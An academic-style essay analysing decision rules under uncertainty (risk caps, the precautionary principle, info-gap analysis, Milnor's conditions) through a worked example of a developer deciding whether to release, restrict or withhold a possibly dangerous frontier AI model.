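A cap on expected harm can distinguish full release from limited release. At p = 10%, the expected harm is 100 for full release and 10 for limited release, so a cap of 20 permits limited release and forbids full release. The regulator could also cap the probability of a harm above a given size. The probability of a loss above 500, for example, is p under full release and zero under limited release. Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for accidents that kill different numbers of people.

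Any cap makes the verdict change abruptly at the threshold. If new evidence lowered the upper bound to 1.01%, the 1% cap would still forbid both releases, although limited release would have an expected utility of 4.93 even at the top of the range. If the upper bound fell to 0.99%, the cap would permit both, including full release, whose expected utility there is about zero. Nobody could measure a difference of 0.02 percentage points. Maxmin expected utility also switches between options at particular values of p, but the two options are equally good there, so a slight error barely reduces expected utility, whereas a slight error just above the 1% cap can reduce it by almost five units.

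The cap also ignores benefits. If both safe payoffs were a hundred times larger, limited release would have an expected utility of 530 at p = 10%, but the cap would still forbid it. A useless model would pass if its upper bound on p were 0.9%. A cap on expected harm has the same defect. The cap of 20 permits limited release at p = 10%, even though the expected harm of 10 exceeds the expected benefit of 5.4. However, a rule that ignores benefits gives developers no reason to exaggerate them, which is an advantage over α-maxmin and minimax regret.

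Regulators can still consider benefits when deciding where to set the limit. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculated the benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect scientific advances.

Many industries use two risk limits instead of one. Risks above the higher limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one need no further action. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless the sacrifice it requires is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Here we assume that phrase means more than three times as large, and we count the benefits a developer gives up as the sacrifice. Between the two limits, full release would then be permissible only if the upper bound on p were below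 about 0.15%, and limited release only if it were below about 2%. Maxmin expected utility would switch at the same points if every loss were three times as large. This method takes account of benefits and makes the jump less important, but its results depend on what "grossly" means.

### Ignoring small risks, and protecting a minimum

Under the *de minimis rule*, a decision maker ignores any risk whose probability is below a certain level, say 0.1%. This prevents tiny probabilities of huge losses from determining every decision. Suppose p is at most 0.05% and the catastrophe payoffs are a thousand times larger. At p = 0.05%, withholding has the highest expected utility, but a developer who follows the de minimis rule treats p as zero and releases the model to everyone. The rule disregards the payoffs, even though they determine whether this release is sensible or reckless.

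The rule requires an upper bound on p, just as a cap does, and its result depends on how people divide up the risk. Twenty routes to catastrophe with a probability of 0.09% each could add up to 1.8%, yet a developer who assessed them one at a time would ignore them all. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which prevents this kind of division.

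Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the *safe minimum standard* in conservation economics in 1952. Richard Bishop later gave it its usual form: preserve enough of a species or habitat to avoid an irreversible loss, unless the cost to society is unacceptably large. For a release, this would mean withholding a possibly catastrophic model unless society would lose too much by going without it. If the most society can accept losing is 50 units, the developer in the example withholds, because withholding loses at most 10. If a safe limited release were worth 60, the standard would no longer require withholding. The rule requires no probability and takes some account of benefits, but its requirement still changes abruptly, this time at 50 units, and above that point it doesn't determine what the developer should do.

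### The precautionary principle

All these limits resemble the *precautionary principle*, which appears in many environmental treaties. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

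Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) treats the principle as a template with three parts. The *harm condition* specifies how bad the threat must be, the *knowledge condition* specifies how much evidence of the threat is needed, and the *remedy* is the precaution to take. For example, a rule could require a developer to restrict access to vetted users if tests give some evidence that its model could help to cause mass deaths. A capability threshold is therefore a version of the principle in which a test result satisfies the knowledge condition.

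The template doesn't specify which decision rule counts as precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover unaided or die anyway. The lake's death is valued at −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water is valued at −5. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12 instead of −17. Minimax regret recommends adding the chemical, because the largest regret is then 5 instead of 7. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary rule, while other writers choose minimax regret.

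### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could reject the weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's. But he argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strong versions forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because regulation also creates risks. In the variant with a rival, for example, full release could lose 1000, limited release 100 and withholding 200, so a rule against any action that might lead to a catastrophe forbids all three. Steel calls the whole criticism the dilemma objection, because it implies that the principle is either trivial or incoherent.

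The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes two things that most versions of the precautionary principle reject: that any risk at all triggers it, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. His reply works well for asbestos, where delay did far more harm than a ban would have done. It is weaker for a frontier model when a rival model is about to appear, because the two risks may then be of similar size. Excluding far-fetched threats with a de minimis condition doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Steel points out, the principle still contradicts itself whenever the harm from the precaution is plausible enough to count. The philosopher Per Sandin would judge a precaution only against the danger it addresses, so giving antibiotics before surgery counts as precautionary despite the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for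 leaving that risk out of the decision.

Steel's answer is *proportionality*, which requires *consistency* and *efficiency*. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To apply these requirements, the decision maker first sets a safety target and defines harm as missing it, then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice.

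In the variant with a rival, suppose the target is to lose no more than 150. Only limited release is certain to meet it, so even a bare possibility of harm is enough to recommend limited release consistently. If the target is instead to lose no more than 50, all three options could miss it, so the developer has to demand stronger evidence of danger. Suppose tests have shown that the developer's own model is dangerous, but nobody outside the rival company has tested the rival's. If only dangers that tests have shown count, the principle recommends withholding. The stricter target has thus led to an option that could lose 200 instead of 100. Steel's procedure removes the contradiction, but the choice now depends on the target, which consistency and efficiency don't determine.

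Efficiency also makes Steel's version more sensitive to benefits than a simple cap. In the original example, without the rival, limited release and withholding both meet the target of 150. Limited release gives up 4 units if the model is safe, while withholding gives up 10, so efficiency favours limited release.

Steel also denies that the weak versions are trivial, because he reads them as excluding any decision rule that leads to inaction when the science is uncertain, including cost-benefit analysis when nobody can supply the probabilities. People do argue for inaction on such grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor come close when they say that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Tokson replies that regulators may follow maximin when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe, which is a de minimis condition without a numerical threshold.

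Steel is skeptical of Gardiner's defense of the precautionary principle, which restricts maximin to cases that meet Rawls's conditions. In those cases, precaution prevents a catastrophe and means giving up little, so most other rules recommend it too. Gardiner's version avoids contradiction, but it gives little help when precaution means giving up a lot, as it does for a developer.

### Peterson's impossibility result

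Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more formal objection. He proves two theorems showing that the principle, as a rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes, conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves both theorems from weaker assumptions.

The first theorem concerns a simple version of the principle, under which one should prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe and be indifferent between options that are equally likely to. This conflicts with the condition that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. If two options have the same chance of catastrophe but one has a better chance of an excellent result instead of a merely good one, the principle ranks them equally, while the condition ranks that one higher. A cap on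 p has a similar weakness, since it cannot distinguish between full and limited release.

The second theorem concerns a much weaker version. It requires the option with the lower chance of catastrophe only if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Consider two plans with the following chances:

| Plan | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Cure for a major disease |
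|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

If one percentage point is a large enough difference, the principle rules out B however valuable the cure is. Peterson's other condition is that people should be willing to make some trade between the chance of catastrophe and the quality of ordinary outcomes. Stewart shows that a contradiction follows if even one such trade is acceptable.

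In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) objects that the condition assumes people can compare fatal outcomes with ordinary ones, which supporters of the principle may deny. After Peterson replied, he maintained this objection in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Steel objects that any figure for how much extra chance of catastrophe would exactly cancel a given benefit is arbitrary. Stewart's proof answers both objections because it requires neither exact compensation nor a general comparison of outcomes. It also allows for likelihoods that nobody can compare, which weakens Randall's complaint that Peterson assumes too much knowledge.

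Stewart's version of the second theorem shows that a supporter of the precautionary principle must believe that no benefit, however large, can justify a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe. The theorem is unsurprising, because the principle forbids every trade of a certain kind and the other condition accepts one. Stefánsson (2018) proves related results in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* and also finds it hard to reconcile the principle with any trade between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A cap on risk avoids the second theorem by allowing such trades below the cap and forbidding them above it, which is also why its verdict changes abruptly there.

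Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution afterwards, for example by using Levi's E-admissibility to narrow the options and a cautious rule to choose among those that remain. Peterson had earlier described a version of the precautionary principle that works in the opposite order, first removing any option with a nonzero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. The order can change the decision. If p lies between 0.01% and 0.3%, full release is the only E-admissible option, so a developer following Stewart's order would choose it. Under Peterson's order, the developer might first remove every option that could lose more than 500, which rules out full release and leaves limited release as the best remaining option.

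### Thresholds for frontier AI

In an early proposal for using risk caps in AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set caps on risk, use them to help decide where to put capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk caps for cyberattacks and biological weapons can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, whereas capability thresholds for different dangers may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Setting a cap in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

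The company could still lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest giving each step of an attack to a separate assessor, so that no assessor controls the total. They also think risk estimates are too unreliable for a cap alone to determine the decision. Exceeding the cap might instead require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Small differences in the estimate near the cap would then matter less, but the cap would also be weaker, because the company could weigh it against other considerations, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

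The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, is stricter. Signatories to its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, define measurable tiers of capability for the main systemic risks and may add estimates of the risk itself. They commit to releasing a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they have to restrict or withhold it, add safeguards and assess it again. They also have to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, so the burden of proof is on the developer. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, thinks the chapter may show what the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

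The chapter also requires a *safety margin* to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose the pass mark is 5%, later improvements could raise the model's score by half, and a more skilful tester could double it. The developer should then release the model only if it scores below about 1.7%. By convention, toxicologists usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to get a limit for people. The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and it lets signatories write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different values of p.

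In their April 2026 review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find that developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept, and that they "often fail to incorporate safety margins". Meta's thresholds stop a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI attach safeguards to successive levels. The missing margins matter more than this difference, because a developer who sets a threshold without one treats a test result as the model's true ability. Uncertainty about that ability is a large part of the reason for having a precautionary threshold.

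The review also finds that many developers measure only a model's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Total risk can therefore rise even if every release passes. Developers also tend to judge each danger separately and seldom say how they combine the risks. If a model has five possible routes to catastrophe and the upper bound for each is 0.9%, it passes a 1% cap on each route. The total could be as high as 4.5%, and at that probability full release has an expected utility of about −35.

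## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the estimate can be

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, devised info-gap analysis for people who have an estimate but cannot say how far off it might be. A developer using the method starts with a best estimate, states what result the decision has to achieve, and calculates how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls short. By contrast, a developer who adds a safety margin to a capability threshold has to decide in advance how large an error to allow for.

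*Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with a beam resting on two supports. The engineers have estimated the load, but they don't know how wrong the estimate is. If the beam can carry 1,000 newtons per metre and they expect 600, the design tolerates an error of up to 400. They can compare this tolerance with that of a shorter or stronger beam without giving any load a probability.

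The method has three parts:

- a model of how the result R(q, u) depends on the chosen option q and an unknown quantity u;
- an *info-gap model*, which is a best estimate of u and a family of ranges U(h) around it, containing only the estimate at h = 0 and widening as h grows;
- a required result r, the least that the decision maker will accept.

The *robustness* of an option is the widest range within which it still meets the requirement:

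robustness of q = max { h : min over u in U(h) of R(q, u) ≥ r }.

Info-gap analysis doesn't require anyone to specify the true value of h. The ranges also have no probabilities attached, and Ben-Haim (2010) insists they don't imply that all the values in a range are equally likely.

### How much error each release can bear

Suppose the developer's best estimate of p is 0.1%, and the ranges allow an error of up to h times that estimate, so that at h = 2, p could be as high as 0.3%. Ben-Haim's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020) uses ranges of this form to analyse choices between lotteries. The result R is the option's expected utility, and only an underestimate of p can make it lower than estimated. Full release then has a robustness of (8.99 − r)/1.01, and limited release has a robustness of (5.894 − r)/0.106. The table gives the tolerable error as a multiple of the estimate, with the highest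 tolerable value of p in brackets.

| Required result | Full release | Limited release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 (0.99%) | 55.6 (5.66%) | Any error |
| 3 | 5.9 (0.69%) | 27.3 (2.83%) | Fails |
| 5.53 | 3.4 (0.44%) | 3.4 (0.44%) | Fails |
| 5.8 | 3.2 (0.42%) | 0.9 (0.19%) | Fails |
| 8.99 | 0 (0.10%) | Fails | Fails |

A more demanding requirement always leaves less room for error in the estimate. A requirement of 8.99, the result that full release would yield if the estimate were exactly right, leaves none. Ben-Haim therefore argues against habitually choosing the option with the best predicted result, since even a tiny error in the wrong direction means missing the prediction. Lowering the requirement by one unit increases the tolerable error by 9.4 times the estimate for limited release, but by only about 1.0 times the estimate for full release.

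### When the ranking reverses

A *robustness curve* plots robustness against the required result. The curves for full and limited release cross at a requirement of about 5.5, where the ranking of the two options changes. Ben-Haim calls this change a *preference reversal*. Curves cross when one option has the better estimated result but is also more uncertain. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) calls such a choice an "innovation dilemma" and argues that a decision maker should take the familiar option if a modest result is acceptable, and the more promising one if a modest result would be a failure.

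In the release example, the reversal also limits what a developer can claim. The curves cross where the highest tolerable p is the break-even probability of 0.44%, so under any requirement high enough to favour full release, full release is robust only to values of p below 0.44%. A developer who says that the company needs a result of 5.8 therefore hasn't justified full release to anyone who thinks p might be 1%.

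Withholding also changes rank, and much more abruptly. It ranks first when the requirement is 0, because it meets that requirement however wrong the estimate is. If the requirement rises to 0.1, withholding fails and limited release ranks first, with a robustness of 54.7. A regulator who wants a release to be no worse than withholding would therefore withhold the model, while one who wants it to be slightly better would permit limited release. Ben-Haim accepts that the method does not determine a unique rational decision, and offers it as a tool for exploring options.

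### Robustness and the chance of success

Ben-Haim's best argument for the method is that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, even though nobody knows the probabilities. The release example satisfies these conditions. At a requirement of 3, full release succeeds for any p up to 0.69% and limited release for any p up to 2.83%. Limited release succeeds whenever full release does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever anyone believes about p.

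"Success" here means only reaching the required expected utility. At a requirement of 5.8, full release is at least as likely to succeed as limited release, for the same reason. But if p turns out to be 10%, full release has an expected utility of −91 and limited release has one of −4.6, and the method counts both as failures. This seems a worse defect for a possible catastrophe than for most engineering problems, where a beam that breaks is about as useless whether the overload was slight or heavy.

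A developer can partly fix this problem by adding a second requirement, though the developer must then justify both. One of Ben-Haim's methods for combining requirements scores each option by the smallest error that would make it fail either one. If expected harm must also stay below 1.5, full release tolerates an error of only 0.5 times the estimate, while limited release tolerates 0.9 times and so ranks higher.

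Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors in financial markets often behave as if they maximise robustness. He suggests that competition has eliminated those who bet badly. This evidence gives the method some support in settings where people make many bets and survive most of their losses, but it has little bearing on a release that could end in catastrophe.

### Looking for windfalls

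Errors can also be favourable. *Opportuneness* is the smallest error in the estimate that would make some very good result possible:

opportuneness of q = min { h : max over u in U(h) of R(q, u) ≥ w },

where w is the windfall the decision maker hopes for. A small figure is good, because it means that a slight surprise could be enough. For a windfall of 9.5, full release has an opportuneness of about 0.5, since p would have to be half the estimate or less. Limited release can never yield more than 6, so no error would make this windfall possible.

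Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. This would be reckless in the release example. Full and limited release are equally robust at a requirement of 5.53, and opportuneness then favours full release, even though its expected utility falls more than nine times as fast as that of limited release as p rises above the developer's estimate.

### Is it maximin under another name?

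Ben-Haim's 2006 book describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that it is a special case of maximin. In his proof, the decision maker chooses an option and the width of a range together. The score is the width if the option meets the requirement everywhere in the range, and zero otherwise. Maximin then selects the most robust option and the widest range it can tolerate. With a requirement of 3, for example, limited release with a width of 27.3 scores 27.3. With a width of 28 it scores zero, because p could then be 2.9% and the option would miss the requirement.

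Ben-Haim replies that maximin and info-gap analysis need different information and can lead to different choices. Maximin requires knowing how bad things could get, while info-gap analysis requires knowing what result is acceptable. For example, a developer who can defend a range for p up to 10% withholds the model under maxmin expected utility. With a requirement of 3, info-gap analysis selects limited release, even though no option can guarantee 3 across the whole range. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer could always describe the second choice as a worst-case one by supposing that the developer believes in a narrower range, such as one ending at 2.8%, but developers can't adjust their beliefs to justify a choice.

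Sniedovich's proof is correct, and it refutes the claim that info-gap analysis is radically new. It gives a developer no reason to avoid the method, though, because info-gap analysis and ordinary maximin address different questions about a release. The worst case in his construction concerns how much error an option can bear, while in ordinary maximin it concerns the payoff.

### Does it matter where the search begins?

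His other criticism is more damaging. The calculation starts at the estimate and stops where the requirement fails, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. In the example, limited release has a robustness of 27.3 at a requirement of 3 whether the highest possible value of p is 3% or 100%. Sniedovich argues that under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be substantially wrong, and we can learn little about other values from the region around it. If the estimate is good enough to justify searching there, the uncertainty was not severe.

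He illustrates this with an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% into the first asset. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and its robustness is almost twice that of the first case. An investor who cannot tell which estimates are better has no reason to prefer either split.

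Sniedovich (2012) repeated the charge in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, published in *Risk Analysis*, and Ben-Haim replied in the same issue. He called Sniedovich's discussion "tendentious" and denied that the method is local, because the ranges can keep widening and nobody assumes that the estimate is right. He says that the more robust an option is, the further from the estimate one can trust it. The decision maker has to judge how much robustness is enough. Sniedovich (2022) was still making both criticisms in a review of a later account of the theory.

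For the three original release options, Ben-Haim's argument about ranking is the stronger one. If the developer changes the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%, limited release still meets a requirement of 3 for any p up to 2.83%, and full release for any p up to 0.69%. Limited release therefore still ranks first, but its robustness drops from 27.3 to 4.7. A figure like "27 times the estimate" sounds reassuring partly because the estimate is small, and a developer who wanted to impress a regulator could make the figure larger by lowering the estimate. Stating the highest tolerable probability instead avoids this problem.

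Info-gap analysis sometimes doesn't need a best estimate. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, consider customs officials who must decide how many animals to test in a herd of 250. Missing an infection costs 10 million units. Nobody knows the probability that an animal is infected, except that it is very small, so the analysis uses ranges of probability that start at zero. If the expected cost may not exceed 0.5 million, the most robust choice is to test two animals, which keeps the cost within the limit for infection probabilities up to about 0.02%. If the limit is 3 million, the most robust choice is to test ten, which works up to 0.15%. Troffaes and Gosling also prove that, under fairly general conditions, any option selected in this way is maximal for a suitable set of probabilities. Setting a required result is therefore a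 way to choose among the options that maximality leaves open.

Sniedovich's criticism does apply when options fail in opposite directions. The public defence programme has an expected utility of −12 + 212p, so it meets a requirement of 3 only if p is above 7.1%. A developer starting from an estimate of 0.1% would choose limited release, but at 10% only the programme meets the requirement. If the developer cannot justify a range narrower than 0.01% to 10%, it has no good reason to start from either estimate. Robust decision making avoids a single starting point by testing options across many assumed futures. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) lists a study that compares this method with info-gap analysis on climate policy.

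### The experience of ecologists

Conservation biologists, including Mark Burgman, took up info-gap analysis in the 2000s because they often have to act on very little data before a species disappears, and the method let them compare options without first establishing how uncertain each figure was. One early application ranked ways of protecting the Sumatran rhino.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues were much less enthusiastic in a later review, *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). They advise ecologists to weigh the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than adopt it by default. They want users to explain why it should give insight into their particular problem, not just assert that it can deal with severe and unbounded uncertainty. They also object that users appeal to plausibility "in an ad hoc manner", which contradicts the theory's premise. Sniedovich, who had campaigned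 against the method in Australia for years, quotes these passages on his website in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013).

The objection about plausibility explains why the defence programme is a harder case than the original three options. At a requirement of 3, limited release tolerates every value of p that full release tolerates, and others too, so the developer can rank it higher without judging which values are plausible. But the programme and limited release succeed for entirely different values. To prefer one of them, the developer has to believe that p is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it, and the ranges are not supposed to express that belief.

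### What a developer could use

A developer could still publish the statement "limited release has a positive expected result as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 5.7%, which is 57 times our best estimate". A regulator could dispute the estimate without disputing the 5.7%, and could ask what evidence excludes higher values. For a single unknown p, however, this is the same as the break-even calculation. Info-gap analysis adds a required result, which the developer must defend separately. A company's need for revenue might explain why it wants a result of 5.8, but does not justify asking the public to accept the risk of pursuing it.

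The method is more useful when several figures are uncertain at once. The 5.7% assumes that a catastrophe after limited release would cause a loss of exactly 100, but that loss is also unknown. If the loss can be wrong by the same multiple as p, and the requirement is 0, the robustness of limited release falls from 55.6 to 6.7, and that of full release from 8.9 to 2.2. Limited release now fails once p passes 0.77%, if the loss has also grown to about 770. This calculation assumes that the two errors grow at the same rate. A developer who thinks the loss is much harder to estimate than p should widen the range for the loss faster, which would lower both robustness figures further.

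## What formal argument says about a single, irreversible release

The break-even points that recur under all these rules come from expected utility, which is an average. At p = 0.1%, full release has an expected utility of 8.99, but any single release either gains 10 or loses 1000, and a developer that loses 1000 may not get another try. One could object that expected utility suits insurers and casinos, which bet repeatedly, but should not guide a decision that someone makes only once.

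### Does expected utility need repetition?

One argument for expected utility does depend on repetition. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent bets approaches the expected result, so a person who always takes the bet with the higher expected payoff almost certainly does better in the end. When a rare loss dominates the average, this takes a great many bets. After a thousand full releases at p = 0.1%, the average payoff would still typically differ from its expected value by about one unit, and an early catastrophe could end the series. The argument doesn't apply to a developer with only one model to release.

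In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson showed how easily people confuse the long-run argument with expected utility. He had offered some colleagues a bet on a single coin toss. They could choose the side, and would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about one chance in 2,300 of losing money, though the loss could reach $10,000.

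Samuelson proved that this combination is irrational for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, the colleague would face a single bet and refuse it. Knowing this, he would treat the 99th toss as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. The proof needs the condition about wealth because someone who would accept the single bet when slightly richer may reasonably accept the series. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) describes one group of economists that looked for the utility functions under which nobody would choose as the colleague did, and another that thinks it misguided to refuse a long series of good bets out of faith in expected utility.

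Under expected utility theory, the value of a single bet depends on its own possible outcomes, not on later bets that might make up for a loss. By this standard, a release is justified if its expected utility is positive and unjustified if it is negative, whether or not it can be repeated.

Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to turn out better. It resembles the common thought that a release will probably be fine. In the release example, full release turns out better than the alternatives whenever the model is safe, so this rule selects it at p = 10% and even at p = 49%. The rule can also produce a cycle, ranking X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

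Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Insurers become safer by dividing their risks among more owners. Insuring more ships without dividing the risks only raises the most they could lose. A developer can't do the same, because a global catastrophe already falls on everyone, leaving no one else to share the risk.

The axiomatic argument for expected utility does not rely on repeated bets. It proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Samuelson long doubted the argument. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a 1950 letter from Savage persuaded him with the principle that a sane person prefers an action whose consequence is never worse and sometimes better.

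Suppose a developer prefers limited release to withholding, and a coin toss will decide whether the developer acts on its choice or a court imposes some other outcome. Limited release gives the better result if the developer gets to act, and the choice makes no difference if the court decides. By Savage's principle, the developer should therefore prefer limited release before the toss as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave up this stronger independence condition to allow hedging. They would reply that the court's outcome might hedge against the bad case of limited release, and that the developer may care about this hedge before the toss.

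The disagreement about a single release is therefore over how to treat unknown probabilities, and it would remain even if the developer could release a thousand models. The axioms also have technical weaknesses. Anderson and Zachary point out that Savage's 1954 theorem requires an infinite set of states, and that many later versions require people to rank lotteries over whole actions. They doubt that all these assumptions suit real planning problems. Even a developer who accepts every axiom still has to supply a probability of catastrophe.

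### What a rule without probabilities has to give up

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (a 1951 RAND memorandum, published as a book chapter in 1954) compares decision rules for people who know nothing about which state is true. It lists conditions that each look reasonable and shows which rules satisfy them. "Equal weights" in the table means treating every state as equally likely and maximising expected utility, as Harsanyi proposed.

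| Condition | What it requires | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz (α below 1) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all options on a list without cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Renaming or reordering options and states changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
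| Continuity | A ranking that holds as payoffs approach some limit also holds at the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero point of utility changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding an option leaves the ranking of the others alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
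| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | If two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Suppose releasing a model gains 6 if it is safe and loses 6 if it is dangerous, while withholding it yields 0 either way. By column linearity, adding 6 to both options in the dangerous state doesn't change their ranking. Release then yields 6 if the model is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, and withholding yields the reverse. The options differ only in which state yields the 6, so by symmetry they are equally good, and the two states count equally. Now split "safe" into two states, according to whether people use the model mainly for programming or mainly for writing. By column duplication, the options should still be equally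 good. But the same reasoning gives all three states equal weight. Release gains 6 in two of them and loses 6 in one, so it should rank above withholding.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates the general result behind this contradiction. Equal weights is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, independence of irrelevant alternatives and column linearity, but it fails column duplication. Cordone (2024) qualifies this in the university lectures *Decision-making under ignorance*, saying that no method can satisfy the conflicting conditions "without additional information".

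Even without column linearity, the conflict remains if dominance is made slightly stronger. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, requires an option to rank higher if it is better in some state and at least as good in the others. Suppose option A pays (2, 1) across two states and option B pays (1, 2). By symmetry they are equally good. Splitting the second state in two shouldn't change that, so A, now (2, 1, 1), and B, now (1, 2, 2), should still be equally good. Option C, which pays (2, 2, 1), is B with the first and third states swapped, so it is as good as B and therefore as good as A. But C is better than A in the middle state and equal in the others, so dominance ranks it higher. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the states, and that critics shouldn't single out equal weights for this.

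### Which conditions matter for a release

Symmetry is the condition a developer has most reason to reject. It makes the labels "safe" and "dangerous" interchangeable, but a developer who can defend an upper bound of 10% on p knows that they are not. Without symmetry, expected utility with any fixed p satisfies all the other conditions, because splitting "safe" in two divides its probability between the two new states. This doesn't help the developer find p, but it means Milnor's result describes more extreme ignorance than most developers have.

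Column duplication matters a great deal to anyone who is that ignorant, because no list of the ways a model might be safe or dangerous is the natural one. Dividing "safe" into seventeen kinds was enough to change the recommendation of Harsanyi's rule from withholding to limited release. But Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a rule satisfying column duplication, ordering, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak form of dominance can consider only the best and worst outcome of each option. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) presents this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, gives an example that makes the result harder to accept. One option yields 0 in the first of a hundred states and 1 in the other 99, and another option does the reverse.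 Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally because their best and worst outcomes are the same. Hurwicz's defence is that someone completely ignorant has no reason to think the true state is more likely to be among the 99. A developer with any evidence about how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe would not accept that defence.

The same chapter defends column linearity with the example of a $10 bonus that a person receives in one state whatever they choose, and which therefore should not affect the choice. Suppose foreign governments will send aid worth 110 units if models of this kind prove dangerous, whatever the developer does. The worst outcome of limited release rises from −100 to 6, while that of withholding stays at 0. A developer following maximin therefore switches to limited release because of aid that would arrive either way. Under minimax regret or equal weights, the aid makes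 no difference. I find the bonus argument convincing when payoffs are utilities, since those already reflect how much an extra unit is worth to someone in trouble.

Minimax regret fails only one condition in the table, independence of irrelevant alternatives. A regulator can more easily accept this failure because publishing the menu of options limits the harm it can do. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) goes further and, citing an argument by the economist Amartya Sen, holds that violating an axiom is no reason to dismiss a rule without considering the decision at hand. Convexity hardly matters here, since few regulators would decide on a release at random.

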